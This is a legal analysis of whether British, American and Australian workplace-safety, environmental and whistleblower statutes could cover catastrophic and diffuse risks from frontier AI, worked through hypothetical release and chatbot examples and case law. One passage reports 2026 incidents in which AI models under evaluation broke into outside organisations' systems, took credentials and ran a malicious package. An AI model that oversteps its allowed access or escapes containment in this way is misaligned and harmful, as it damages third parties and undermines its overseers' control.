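# Whether Health, Safety and Environmental Law Covers Catastrophic and Diffuse AI Risks

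## The legal question and two examples to test it

Health, safety and environmental law is the set of statutes that require businesses to prevent injury, illness and pollution. Legislators wrote much of it in the 1970s, with factories, building sites, mines and chimneys in mind. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) are also businesses, with employees, premises and products that affect people outside the company. The question of interpretation is whether these duties, together with the laws that protect workers who report dangers, already cover the very large or very widespread harms that advanced AI might cause.

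*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the companies that develop them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gave OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet as examples from March 2025, but newer models have since overtaken both. A *catastrophic risk* is a chance, often small or unknown, of one event that kills or injures many people (some recent statutes set their own thresholds). *Diffuse harm* is harm to a large population where statisticians can estimate the total but nobody can identify the individual victims. An *unrealised risk* has not yet produced the harm it threatens. *Endangerment* is exposure to danger, whether or not injury follows. For example, a driver who speeds past a school endangers the children even if none of them is hurt.

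### Why old statutes come into it

People look to old statutes mostly because there are few new ones. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that the UK has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. The government's AI Security Institute tests models, but it is not a regulator and depends on developers' voluntary cooperation. The committee listed ten gaps, including the lack of a definition of acceptable risk, the lack of any power to halt a deployment, and insufficient protection for whistleblowers. Its recommendations included a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm. That recommendation is some evidence that existing duties fall short, but it does not establish that none of them applies.

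The gap follows from a policy choice. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces how successive British governments told existing regulators to govern AI where businesses use it, and left its development alone. A 2022 policy paper asked those regulators to focus on "high-risk concerns rather than hypothetical or low risks". That instruction suits catastrophic risks poorly, because they remain hypothetical until they happen. Parliament's human rights committee reported in September 2026 that the UK laws that could apply to AI do so mainly at deployment, and leave responsibility with users rather than designers (*Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks posed by AI*). But *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model could escape control or be stolen while its developer is still building it.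 The paper also notes that the EU's AI Act places obligations on the developers of the most capable general-purpose models, so not every jurisdiction has this gap.

Safety law might fill this gap because much of it is general. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the main British regulator of workplace safety, says its governing statute sets objectives without prescribing how to achieve them, and therefore applies whatever technology a business uses. HSE also says the central principle is that those who create risks are best placed to control them. Taken alone, that principle fits AI developers fairly well.

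In practice regulators have applied the old law more narrowly. HSE's account of its AI work centres on AI in workplaces, in machinery and at major-hazard sites. Mondaq's *Is AI Raising The Bar On Your WHS Obligations?* describes a similar pattern in Australia, where AI is treated as a hazard to the workers it monitors and allocates tasks to. In a written answer available in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the junior technology minister Kanishka Narayan gave data protection, competition, equality law and online safety as examples of rules that already apply to AI. His examples did not include health and safety law. A list of examples is weak evidence, but it suggests that ministers were not thinking of the safety statutes as a control on frontier AI.

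Bommasani and colleagues report that California's governor also ordered state agencies in 2023 to evaluate their authority under existing law. They recommend reviewing such powers to find where new ones may be necessary, and they argue that policy should draw on modelling, simulation and adversarial testing as well as harms already observed. They concede that experts disagree about how probable the severe harms are, and a court applying an old statute would face the same disagreement.

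According to Mondaq's *AI Liability*, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a body backed by the Ministry of Justice, considers English common law (the law that judges develop through cases) flexible enough to deal with harm from AI, although the taskforce lists the scale and diffusion of harm among the sources of uncertainty. But the taskforce is addressing who pays after somebody has suffered harm. This report looks at safety statutes because they can require precautions before anyone is hurt.

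### Three families of law

The first family consists of safety duties on employers. In Great Britain the main statute is the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, which imposes broad duties on employers towards their workers and, importantly for AI, towards other people whom the business may affect. The *general duty clause* in section 5(a)(1) of the American Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised serious hazards, but it protects only employees. Inspectors can enforce both duties without a regulation that mentions the particular machine or AI model.

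Some environmental statutes restrict what a business may put into air, water or soil, commonly through permits and lists of substances. Others, such as the US National Environmental Policy Act, require public authorities to study a project's environmental effects before carrying it out or approving it. These statutes at first seem a poor fit for AI, because a model is not a substance and a company can release one without a public authority's approval. But environmental law has dealt for decades with uncertain harm and unidentifiable victims, and some statutes let regulators act on evidence of danger that falls well short of proof of injury.

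The remaining family of laws protects people who disclose dangers. A *protected disclosure* is a report of wrongdoing or danger that an employer may not legally punish a worker for making. These laws do not directly make products safer, but they matter because AI developers hold most of the information about their own models, and an employee may be the only person outside management who knows of a problem. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* reports that former employees told the Commons committee about contractual restrictions and financial disincentives that discourage staff from raising concerns. Whistleblower laws often protect a worker who reasonably believed in the danger but was mistaken, so this family may cover unrealised risks more readily than the other two.

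### What has to be settled under each statute

Whether a statute covers an AI risk depends on several separate conditions, and a risk can meet most of them but fail one.

Someone must owe a duty to the people at risk. A duty that an employer owes only to its own employees does not protect a member of the public who catches a disease, however careless the employer was. The danger must also be likely enough. Statutes express this in words such as "risk", "likely", "significant" or "endanger", seldom with a number, and courts have had to decide what those words mean. Finally, the law must cover the type of harm. Death and physical injury nearly always count, but psychiatric injury, financial loss, stolen data and damage to democratic institutions may not.

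If all of that is in place, the next question is how much precaution the business owes. Some statutes set this by comparing the cost of a safeguard with the risk it would remove. Environmental assessment laws may require only that an agency study a danger and publish its findings, after which it can proceed anyway. Someone must also be able to enforce the duty, such as a government inspector, a prosecutor, a worker with an employment claim, or a private person with *standing*, the right to bring a claim, which usually requires a sufficient injury or threat to the claimant. If only an inspector can enforce the duty, enforcement depends on whether that inspector has the staff, expertise and willingness to act.

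### The release example and the chatbot example

Two hypothetical cases will serve to test each of these laws. Neither describes a real product and neither number is an estimate of anything.

In the *release example*, a company releases a model that has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of contributing to an outbreak of disease, and the outbreak would kill 1,000 people. ("Contributing" because some human being would probably have to misuse the model's help.) The expected number of deaths is the probability multiplied by the loss:

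1/10,000 × 1,000 = 0.1 deaths a year.

No year matches that average, because nobody dies in 9,999 years out of 10,000 and a thousand people die in the other. Over ten years, the chance of an outbreak is only about 1 in 1,000. If twenty companies each released a model that added the same independent risk, the chance of at least one outbreak would be about 1 in 500 a year, though each company could truthfully say that its own model added a risk of 1 in 10,000.

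In the *chatbot example*, a chatbot raises the yearly risk of death by one in a million for each of its 100 million users:

1/1,000,000 × 100,000,000 = 100 deaths a year.

Here the average is a good guide. If the deaths are independent of each other, the total will fall between about 80 and 120 in most years, and the chance of a year with no deaths is below 1 in 10^43. It is practically certain that the product kills people, but nobody can tell from the statistics which people. Suppose that 1 in 200 users would die in any given year from other causes. That is 500,000 deaths, and ordinary random variation would move the figure by about 700 in either direction, so an extra hundred deaths would not be noticeable.

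The chatbot therefore causes a thousand times as many expected deaths as the release, although most people would call the release the catastrophic risk. Statutes do not generally count expected deaths, so there is no reason to assume that they will rank the chatbot as the greater risk or cover both cases.

### Three different probabilities

"How likely is the harm?" can mean three things, and much of the case law depends on which one is meant. A statute might concern the probability that a dangerous event happens at all, that injury follows once it has happened, or that a given person gets hurt. The table gives all three probabilities for both examples. For the release, the added assumption is that the outbreak could reach 100 million people, each equally exposed.

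| | Release example | Chatbot example |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the event in a year | 1 in 10,000 | 1 (the exposure is ordinary use) |
| Probability that somebody dies, given the event | 1 (the example assumes 1,000 deaths) | Practically 1 (about 100 deaths) |
| Probability that a given person dies in a year | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 million |
| Expected deaths in a year | 0.1 | 100 |

If a law applies where death is "likely", its coverage depends on what must be likely. If the outbreak itself must be likely, the release example falls far short. If death must be likely only once an outbreak has begun, the release example easily meets the test. If death must be likely for a particular member of the public, neither example meets it, even though the chatbot causes a hundred deaths a year.

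The risk to each person also depends on how the risk is distributed across the population. The chatbot example spreads it evenly. If it all fell on 100,000 especially vulnerable users instead, each would face a risk of 1 in 1,000, and the expected total would still be 100. A court that cares about the risk to a given person might treat these two cases very differently, so the legal result could depend on how finely anyone has analyzed the data.

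### Proving a small risk

How sure the court must be is a separate probability that is easy to confuse with these. Prosecutors in a criminal case must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, while a claimant in a civil case ordinarily has to show only that the alleged facts are more likely true than not. English lawyers call this civil standard the balance of probabilities, and American lawyers call it the preponderance of the evidence. Both the criminal and civil standards apply in this field. Breach of the general duties in the 1974 Act is a crime, whereas American inspectors usually enforce the general duty clause through civil penalties, and a worker who claims retaliation for a disclosure generally brings a civil claim.

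The standard of proof applies to whatever fact the statute makes relevant, and that fact may be a small probability. A person can be certain that a lottery ticket has one chance in ten million. A prosecutor under an endangerment law would have to make the court sure that a risk of the required size existed, but would not have to show that an outbreak was more likely than not. This is trivial in the release example, because the example supplies the number. With a real model it could be the hardest part of the case. If one credible expert put the yearly chance at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 10 million, the court might not be sure that the risk was large enough.

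In the chatbot example, good population data might prove the overall increase in risk to either standard, but a family that sues over one death must usually show that the chatbot caused *that* death. Of the roughly 500,100 users who die in the year, the chatbot accounts for 100, or about 1 in 5,000. Even if it affected only a single cause of death that would otherwise kill 10,000 users, the chance that it caused any one of those deaths would be about 1 in 100, far below the civil standard. Evidence about a particular death, such as a transcript of the user's last conversations, could raise that chance. The death would then have an identifiable victim and would no longer be diffuse in the relevant sense. Without such evidence, the chatbot falls outside any law that requires proof of individual causation, though it may be covered by a law that requires only proof of exposure to risk.

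### Serious incidents that injure nobody

Incidents disclosed in 2026 showed that an AI failure can be serious without physically injuring anyone. In July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models, during an internal test, had entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and called this "an unprecedented cyber incident". Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials. Later that month Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described models entering the systems of three outside organisations. In the worst case they took credentials and gained access to several hundred rows of production data; in another, a malicious package ran on 15 real systems. None of the three companies reports any injury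 or environmental damage. Computer misuse and data protection law may apply to such events, but a statute confined to life, health and the environment does not cover the theft of credentials. To apply an endangerment law to these incidents, a regulator would have to show that the failure of containment exposed people to a risk of physical harm, for instance because the agents could as easily have entered a hospital's network, and the companies' reports do not establish that.

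## Britain's duty to protect the public from business risks

Section 3(1) of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* is the part of British safety law most likely to cover a frontier AI developer, because it protects people who have no connection with the business. Every employer must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that its business does not expose people it does not employ to "risks to their health or safety". An employer that breaches this duty commits a crime even if nobody is harmed.

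The Court of Appeal said in *C-T Aviation Solutions Ltd v Regina (Health and Safety Executive)* (2015) that the prosecution must prove there was a material risk to non-employees whom the business might affect, and that the risk was materially related to how the defendant ran that business. A material risk is a real one, not a trivial, fanciful or hypothetical one. If the prosecution proves this, the defendant can escape conviction only by showing that it took every reasonably practicable step.

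### Who owes the duty, and to whom

The words "every employer" cover any company with staff in Great Britain, including one that makes only software. But if an American parent company trains and releases a model while its British subsidiary only sells subscriptions, the release is arguably part of the parent's business, not the subsidiary's. Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, would be an easier defendant. Volunteers who publish a model and employ nobody would probably owe no duty.

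The duty concerns how the employer conducts its "undertaking", which according to HSE's *Scope and application of section 3 HSWA* means an enterprise or business. Whether an activity belongs to the undertaking is a question of fact. In *R v Associated Octel* (1996), an independent contractor's employee suffered burns while repairing a tank at Octel's chemical plant, and Octel argued that the repair was the contractor's business. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the repair was part of Octel's undertaking. If an AI developer hired an outside firm to host or test its model, a court might well treat that work as part of the developer's undertaking too.

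C-T Aviation, a small design firm, had redrawn the roads at Luton Airport after the 2007 terrorist attack on Glasgow Airport, when airports had to keep public vehicles 30 metres from their terminals where they could. Passengers now had to cross an access road to get to the new drop-off zone. The crossing was only two metres wide and had no give-way lines. The gap in the railings beside it was much wider, so people could step into the road where the driver of a waiting lorry could not see them. In May 2009 a lorry killed a 79-year-old passenger there. The jury convicted the designers, who neither ran the airport nor drove the lorry, and the court fined them £70,000.

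So a company can commit this offence through a design that other people use after the company has finished its work. Releasing a model is at least as central to an AI developer's business as designing roads was to C-T Aviation's. A developer that hosts its own model also keeps far more control over it than a designer has over a finished road.

The people at risk need not be the business's customers or visitors. In *R v EGS Ltd* (2009), a nine-year-old boy visiting his grandparents' flat leaned through a 160 mm gap beside a pair of electric gates and pressed the exit button, and the opening gate crushed him. The Court of Appeal held that the small company that had installed the gates' electrical components had a case to answer.

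The word "thereby" in section 3 requires a link between the business and the risk. In 2011 the Court of Appeal considered how strong that link must be in an appeal by Veolia, a waste company, which it decided together with one by Tangerine Confectionery. Two men were collecting litter for Veolia beside a dual carriageway, one on foot and the other driving a van behind him. A lorry hit the van and pushed it into the man on foot, killing him. According to The In-House Lawyer's *The future is bright, the future is Tangerine*, Veolia argued that the risk came from a member of the public's negligent driving, which it could not control. The court rejected this because the danger the men faced came from the work Veolia had given them. In *Controlled risks*, Veal, a solicitor whose firm acted in the appeals, explains the result by distinguishing the cause of the risk, which is the Act's concern,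 from the cause of the accident.

### When a danger is real enough

*R v Board of Trustees of the Science Museum* (1993) is the most useful authority for applying section 3 to a harm that has not happened. The museum had two cooling towers containing the bacteria that cause legionnaires' disease. Nobody had caught the disease, and the trustees argued that the prosecution had not proved any actual risk to the public. The Court of Appeal upheld the conviction. Lord Justice Steyn took the ordinary meaning of "risks" to include the possibility of danger, partly because a narrower reading would make the Act harder to enforce and so less effective in protecting public health.

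The parallel with AI is fairly close. A developer's servers can hold a dangerous model before anyone has misused it, much as the towers held bacteria that had infected nobody. Section 3 has no exemption for products still in development, so it could apply before a model is released. Parliament's human rights committee found that most of the UK law relevant to AI does not apply at that stage. But a laboratory can identify legionella and doctors know what it does to people, while experts disagree about how to tell whether a model has a dangerous capability and how much the model adds to what a criminal could do without it.

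A developer would prefer to rely on *Regina v Porter* (2008). A three-year-old at a private school jumped from some playground steps and injured his head. He caught the infection MRSA in hospital and died. A jury convicted the headmaster, but the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction because the Act was not meant to cover this sort of risk. Lord Justice Moses accepted that no single test separates real risks from hypothetical ones. But he thought it highly relevant that children had used those steps, or jumped off them, day after day without a recorded accident. The steps also had no construction faults.

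An AI company's own clean record would be almost no evidence that the risk of a rare catastrophe is low. In the release example, ten years would almost certainly pass without an outbreak, and ruling out a risk of that size with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 accident-free years of use. Frontier models have not had thousands of trials, as the steps in *Porter* in effect had. Moses called the absence of accidents one indicator but not a conclusive one, so a court could give it little weight here without departing from his reasoning.

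The House of Lords considered the meaning of "risk" in *Chargot*, later in 2008. A dumper truck had tipped over on a building site and buried its driver, Shaun Riley, under its load of soil. CMS, in *R v Chargot*, notes that there were no witnesses and that nobody ever established the precise cause. The Lords held that section 3 describes a result the employer must achieve, and that the prosecution need only prove the employer did not achieve it. They rejected the defendants' argument that the prosecution had to identify the particular acts or omissions that broke the law. Lord Hope added that the law does not aim for an "entirely risk free" environment, but concerns material risks which "any reasonable person would appreciate and take steps to guard against".

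That ruling helps prosecutors much less where there has been no injury, because an accident is itself evidence that a risk existed. Lord Hope, whose speech the Court of Appeal quoted at length in *EGS*, said that a case in which the alleged risk has not led to injury "cannot be dealt with so easily", and that the prosecution must then identify the particular risk and prove how the duty was breached. In a frontier AI case without injury, a general claim that advanced models are dangerous would therefore not be enough. The prosecutor would need to explain which capability of which model created the danger, how that might lead to deaths, and where the developer's precautions fell short.

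*Chargot* also left some doubt about whether the prosecution must prove that a reasonable person would have foreseen the risk. The trial judge in the gates case thought so and stopped the section 3 charge against EGS. The Court of Appeal reversed him. It held that a material risk is one that is more than trivial or fanciful, and that Lord Hope's reasonable person can help a jury think about this but is not something extra the prosecution must prove. It also treated foreseeability as irrelevant to whether a risk exists.

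The Tangerine and Veolia judgment moved away from that last point. A worker at Tangerine's sweet factory was clearing a blockage in a machine when it restarted, trapped him and killed him. The company argued that it could not have foreseen his decision to ignore the instruction to isolate the machine first. Lord Justice Hughes held that foreseeability of danger is relevant to whether a material risk exists, but that the prosecution does not have to prove that the particular accident was foreseeable. He also said that the Act in effect requires employers to "think deliberately about things which are not obvious". The In-House Lawyer described the judgment as a slight shift in favour of the defence. The shift probably makes little difference to AI developers in cases of biological misuse, because a company that tests its models for that danger can hardly claim not to have foreseen it. It would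 matter more if a model failed in some wholly new way.

C-T Aviation tried to extend *Porter* by arguing that pedestrians and vehicles collide everywhere and that society tolerates this. The Court of Appeal refused to treat everyday risk as a complete answer. The jury had to consider the particular crossing, its location and its features. The court also saw considerable force in the prosecution's warning that comparison with lower standards elsewhere could produce a "race to the bottom". A court would probably give the same reply to an AI company that pointed to equally risky models from its competitors.

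None of these cases sets a numerical threshold for materiality. In Pump Court's *Risk not want not* (2015), the barrister Austin Stoton remarked that there was surprisingly little authority on what "risk" means, given how central the word is to these prosecutions, and that the Luton judgment had not clarified it. Judges have repeatedly left the question to juries. That gives prosecutors room to argue that the law covers a new kind of risk, but it also leaves developers with no threshold they can look up to check whether they have exceeded it.

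### The burden of proof under section 40

Under section 40, once the prosecution has made the court sure that a business exposed people to a material risk, the business must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more than it did, but only on the balance of probabilities. This involves weighing the cost of further precautions against the risk. In the High Court case *Smith v Gatwick Airport Ltd* (2003), the airport's lawyer argued that the prosecution must first produce some evidence on reasonable practicability. Mr Justice Harrison doubted this but did not have to decide it.

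In an AI prosecution, scientific disagreement about whether the model was dangerous at all would help the developer, because the prosecution has to overcome it. Uncertainty would help the prosecution if the danger was clear but nobody knew whether another month of testing or a stricter filter would have reduced it. It seems reasonable that the developer should have to explain its own safeguards, since it knows most about them.

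Section 37 also makes directors and managers liable if their consent, connivance or neglect led to the company's offence. The court in *Chargot* fined a director £75,000 under this section, and for more recent offences judges can also impose prison sentences of up to two years.

### The release and the chatbot under section 3

Suppose a British company releases the model in the release example. The company is an employer, the release is part of its undertaking, and almost none of the people an outbreak might kill are its employees. The main question is then whether a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an outbreak that kills 1,000 people is a material risk.

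The defence would argue that the risk to any one person is about 1 in a billion a year, which is trivial by any ordinary standard. The prosecution would reply that a possible thousand deaths are not trivial. Section 3 refers to risks to *their* health or safety, which might help the defence by suggesting that each person's risk should be considered separately, but the court in *Science Museum* accepted a possibility of danger to the public at large as enough.

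The Luton case gives a rough idea of how small an individual risk can be and still count as material. The Court of Appeal found "ample evidence" of material risk at the airport's crossing. The airport handled 8 to 9 million passengers a year, so one death a year at the crossing would have meant an average risk of about 1 in 8.5 million per passenger. The court made no such calculation. Not every passenger used the crossing, so the risk to those who did was higher, and the jury knew that a woman had died there. Still, the result would be hard to reconcile with a rule that dismisses every individual risk below one in a million. The release example's risk of 1 in a billion is more than a hundred times smaller than the Luton figure, and no decision seems to settle whether such a risk is too small to count when the possible loss is so large.

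A jury could probably convict on the stated numbers. Lord Hope's test supports that result, since a reasonable person who knew of a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a thousand people would take steps against it. For a real model, however, those numbers would have to be estimated. The Luton case went to the jury even though the prosecution's own experts disagreed on some points, so expert disagreement does not by itself defeat a prosecution. But those experts could visit and measure the crossing, whereas estimates for a real model could differ so much that a jury could not be sure.

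The chatbot example avoids some of these difficulties. Exposure is certain, and the risk to each user is a thousand times the individual risk in the release example. The offence does not require the defendant to have caused an injury, so the prosecution would not have to show that the chatbot killed any particular person, a requirement that would defeat a bereaved family's civil claim.

Asbestos prosecutions are probably the nearest precedent. In 2011 a court fined Marks and Spencer £1 million for failures in managing asbestos during the refurbishment of its Reading store. Nobody died immediately, as The In-House Lawyer points out, but asbestos can kill people long after they breathe it. LCCSA's note of a 2012 appeal records a ruling that a jury should decide whether a contractor's removal of asbestos from a department store had created a material risk. But decades of medical evidence have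 established the danger of asbestos, and a prosecutor would need comparable evidence about the chatbot. A finding that users die slightly more often than non-users would not be enough, because people who choose to use a chatbot may differ from those who do not. Evidence that it gave wrong advice about drug doses, or encouraged suicidal users, would be much closer to the particular risk that Lord Hope wanted prosecutors to identify.

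### A crime by somebody else

In the release example, somebody would probably have to misuse the model deliberately for harm to occur. The other driver in *Veolia* was at most careless, and a jury acquitted the lorry driver at Luton, so neither case decides whether a third party's serious crime breaks the link between the business and the risk. English criminal law often treats a free and deliberate act as breaking the chain of causation between someone else's earlier conduct and a death. But that doctrine concerns responsibility for the death, and a company can commit the section 3 offence without causing one. HSE also expects employers who use AI to address cyber security threats in their risk assessments. Many of those threats are deliberate attacks by outsiders, so HSE evidently thinks an employer's responsibility for safety can extend to risks from other people's crimes.

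The developer can argue more strongly that its release added little danger. If a criminal could get the same help from a library or another company's model, the release may make almost no difference, and the risk is then hardly related to the developer's business. C-T Aviation's comparison with other crossings was weaker, because a bad crossing in another town did not affect the pedestrians at Luton, whereas another source of the same help does change the effect of a release. But if twenty developers each made this argument about the other nineteen, none would be responsible for a danger they had created together. Veal notes that one company's duties may apply at the same time as another's, which gives a court some reason to resist that outcome.

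### Software, workplaces and foreign victims

The duty in section 3 does not depend on any machine. Section 1(3) expressly includes risks from the manner of conducting an undertaking, alongside risks from plant, substances and premises. These provisions count against another argument a developer might make, that the Act is about machinery and substances, not software.

The objection has more force against section 6, which places duties on those who design, manufacture, import or supply an "article for use at work". The Act defines such an article mainly as plant, which includes machinery, equipment and appliances, and it is not obvious that a downloadable model is any of these. Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Work and Pensions* records the department's answer that section 6 "applies to artificial intelligence and machine learning software". The department added that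 section 6(1)(b) requires whatever testing is necessary to ensure that the article is safe, and that the supplier must develop tests sufficient to show this. That would be a demanding rule for a frontier developer, but a ministerial answer does not bind a court. Section 6 is also concerned with safety while someone at work is using the article, so it might protect a technician who follows a model's bad instructions, but it fits poorly with cases such as a terrorist using a model at home or a teenager talking to a chatbot at night.

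The Act's purposes include protecting the public from risks connected with "the activities of people at work", so the victim does not have to be at work. Engineers who train and release a model are at work. The gates that killed the boy in *EGS* were outside a block of flats, and the installers had already left. A developer could distinguish that case by arguing that the installers had built a physical hazard, whereas a model becomes dangerous only when a user does something with it. That distinction does not seem strong, because the gates were also dangerous only when somebody pressed the button.

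Foreign victims are a more serious difficulty. British criminal statutes normally apply only within the country. Section 84 allows the government to extend the 1974 Act by order to people and activities outside Great Britain, and it has done so for offshore installations, among other things. The need for an order suggests that the Act does not otherwise protect people abroad. A prosecutor could argue that a developer who releases a model from London commits the offence in London, wherever the victims live, but no court appears to have decided the point. The prosecutor could also charge only the exposure of people in Britain. If 5 million of the chatbot's 100 million users lived there, the case would still be substantial, with five expected deaths a year. If the developer has no business in Britain, the Act is unlikely to help, even if all the victims are British.

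### What HSE covers and what it enforces

HSE describes three parts of its role in its statement on regulating AI. It regulates AI that affects health and safety in workplaces where it is the enforcing authority. As a market surveillance authority under product safety law, it checks AI in the design, manufacture and supply of workplace machinery and products. It also has a role where AI affects its work "to protect people and places". The 2024 version of the statement, which Burges Salmon's *Regulating AI* summarised, mentioned building safety, chemicals and pesticides, but the current version does not.

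The third part is vague enough to include a model's risks to the general public, but HSE has not explained it that way. Its research has looked at industrial uses. Safety+Health's *British agency report looks at AI in safety and health* describes an HSE study of about 250 cases in maintenance, safety management, equipment control and worker monitoring. HSE plans new guidance for 2026/27 on how health and safety law applies to AI, which may clarify its position.

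HSE also chooses which breaches of section 3 to pursue. Its enforcement policy, *Section 3 of the Health and Safety at Work etc Act 1974*, gives high priority to construction and to major hazards such as the nuclear industry, and generally gives less to other areas. Where a breach seems to have contributed to a risk, HSE should still consider investigating if the risk is high or the interests of justice require it. If another authority has relevant powers, HSE considers whether it or that authority has the better powers and expertise.

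HSE's *Priorities for enforcement of Section 3 of the HSWA 1974* (2003, revised 2015) lists fourteen areas of lower priority where other regulators have responsibilities, including consumer safety. HSE will not ordinarily investigate consumer goods if the Consumer Protection Act 1987 provides an adequate penalty, and it cites a 1975 letter in which the Secretary of State said that the safety authorities were not responsible for products sold to the public. On hazardous leisure pursuits, HSE believes that people competent to judge a risk to themselves should be free to run it, provided they do not threaten others. An inspector could easily apply the same reasoning to adults who use a chatbot.

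However, neither a policy nor a minister's letter can amend an Act. HSE's main reason for not intervening is that somebody else is responsible. That reason is weak in the release example, because the AI Security Institute is not a regulator and the people at risk from an outbreak have not chosen to use anything.

The right authority might be a local council rather than HSE. Councils enforce health and safety law in most offices, and an inspector from Crawley Borough Council prosecuted the Gatwick case. An AI company in a London office block could therefore be the responsibility of a London borough.

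There appears to be no reported case in which HSE, a council or a court has applied section 3 to a model's wider risks to the public. This does not mean the law excludes those risks, since courts rule only on cases prosecutors bring, and HSE's priorities give it little reason to bring such a case.

Section 22 allows inspectors, without prosecuting, to serve a prohibition notice to stop an activity they believe involves a risk of serious personal injury. If section 3 covers the danger from a model, inspectors arguably already have the power to halt a deployment, which the Commons committee listed as missing from UK law. A developer could appeal to an employment tribunal, where the inspector would have to defend a technical judgement about a frontier model, and a borough council is unlikely to employ anyone who could make that judgement.

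## How much precaution "reasonably practicable" requires

An employer that has exposed the public to a material risk still has a defence if it was not reasonably practicable to do more. The usual test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a civil case about a miner's death, in which the Court of Appeal had to decide whether the Coal Board could reasonably have secured the roof and sides of an underground roadway. Lord Justice Asquith said the risk must be weighed against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it. The employer succeeds only by showing a "gross disproportion" between them, with the risk insignificant compared to the sacrifice. Lord Justice Tucker added that cost should carry less weight as the risk grows.

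Under *Edwards*, the law can require a precaution that costs more than the benefit it brings. An employer may have to pay £2 million for a safeguard that brings £1 million of benefit, even though an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject it. The duty is also stricter than the ordinary duty of care in negligence. Lord Brown said in *Chargot* that section 3 requires more than reasonable care, as the Court of Appeal recalled in the electric gates case.

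### What goes on the scales

HSE has told its inspectors to calculate the sacrifice by adding the cost of installing and running the safeguard to any productivity lost as a direct result, then subtracting what the employer gains from it. They are to ignore whether the employer can afford it. A start-up therefore cannot argue that it lacks the money, and an inspector should not demand more of a large AI company just because it is rich.

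The sacrifice weighed against the risk is the employer's own. If a developer delays a model, its lost revenue arguably counts, but the benefits that users miss in the meantime do not obviously count. A partial exception applies where a precaution creates its own dangers. HSE says an employer should not introduce a measure whose risks, when properly controlled, exceed those it would prevent. Suppose a filter stopped a chatbot from answering any medical question. If more people died for lack of advice than the filter saved, the developer would have a good argument against it.

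AI companies sometimes argue that a cautious developer would lose its users to a careless one. *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), HSE's main statement of how it makes decisions about risk, considers a similar argument about railways. It says a train operator need not consider whether higher fares would push passengers into cars, which are more dangerous, because the operator does not control that choice. By the same reasoning, HSE would probably give little weight to a developer's prediction about where its users might go.

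Most employers never do these calculations. HSE usually compares their precautions with established good practice, and assumes that whoever set the practice has already weighed cost against risk. It also warns that a practice can be universal in an industry without being good. Frontier developers have no HSE code for the dangers their models pose to the public, so they would have to justify their precautions more directly.

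### The Australian version

Australia's model Work Health and Safety Act, which every jurisdiction except Victoria has adopted in some form, defines "reasonably practicable" in section 18. A court weighs all relevant matters, including the likelihood of the risk, the degree of harm that might result, what the business knew or ought reasonably to have known about the hazard and ways of controlling it, and whether those controls were available and suitable. It considers cost last, including whether the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

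The Australian list will often lead to the same result as *Edwards*, but section 18 expressly makes knowledge a factor. Because it includes what a business "ought reasonably to know", a developer cannot benefit by not testing its model for dangerous capabilities. In Britain, the Court of Appeal said in the gates case that whether an accident was foreseeable may matter to the reasonable practicability defence. But Australian prosecutors must prove that the business failed to do something reasonably practicable, whereas section 40 requires a British defendant to prove that it did everything reasonably practicable.

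Neither version sets a numerical threshold. In the release example, the low likelihood favours the developer and the possible thousand deaths favour the prosecution, but section 18 contains no rule for combining the two.

### HSE's limits on tolerable risk

HSE has numbers, though they are policy and not law. It divides risks into three regions. It would rule out an *unacceptable* risk whatever the benefits, unless there were exceptional reasons. People may live with a *tolerable* risk for its benefits, provided the employer keeps it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), which HSE treats as the same test as in section 3. A *broadly acceptable* risk is one that people generally regard as insignificant.

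HSE puts the upper limit of tolerable risk at a 1 in 1,000 chance of death a year for workers, and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public when others impose the risk on them "in the wider interest of society". It regards a risk below 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable for both groups. Under a separate criterion for disasters, an accident that kills 50 or more people in a single event is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year.

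HSE took the disaster criterion from Canvey Island on the Thames, where a large group of industrial installations stood near homes. Ministers judged the risk there just tolerable after Parliament had discussed it and the operators had made improvements. The criterion therefore reflects a political decision about one place. HSE says the criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not be valid even for a burst dam or a crowd crush. An outbreak to which an AI model contributed is even less like the risk ministers considered.

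HSE still relies on this framework and says that its principles have not changed, but that the framework is not guidance for employers. In June 2025, HSE was reviewing its separate guidelines for inspectors but did not intend to change those principles.

The table applies the limits to the two examples. For the release, the outbreak is assumed to stay within Britain and expose all of its roughly 68 million residents equally. Each resident's risk is then 0.1 expected deaths divided by 68 million, or about 1.5 in a billion a year.

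| HSE's line | Release example | Chatbot example |
|---|---|---|
| Individual upper limit: 1 in 10,000 a year | Far below | 100 times below |
| Individual lower line: 1 in 1 million a year | Nearly 700 times below | Exactly on it |
| Accident killing 50 or more: 1 in 5,000 a year | Half the limit | No single accident |
| The same, extended to 1,000 deaths: 1 in 100,000 a year (arithmetic, not law) | 10 times above | No single accident |

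Read literally, the disaster criterion does not condemn the release. A thousand deaths is certainly "50 or more", but a frequency of 1 in 10,000 is within the limit of 1 in 5,000. The release fails only if the limit becomes stricter as the death toll rises. The simplest way to do that is to keep the frequency multiplied by the deaths constant:

50 × 1/5,000 = 0.01, so for 1,000 deaths the limit is 0.01 ÷ 1,000 = 1 in 100,000 a year.

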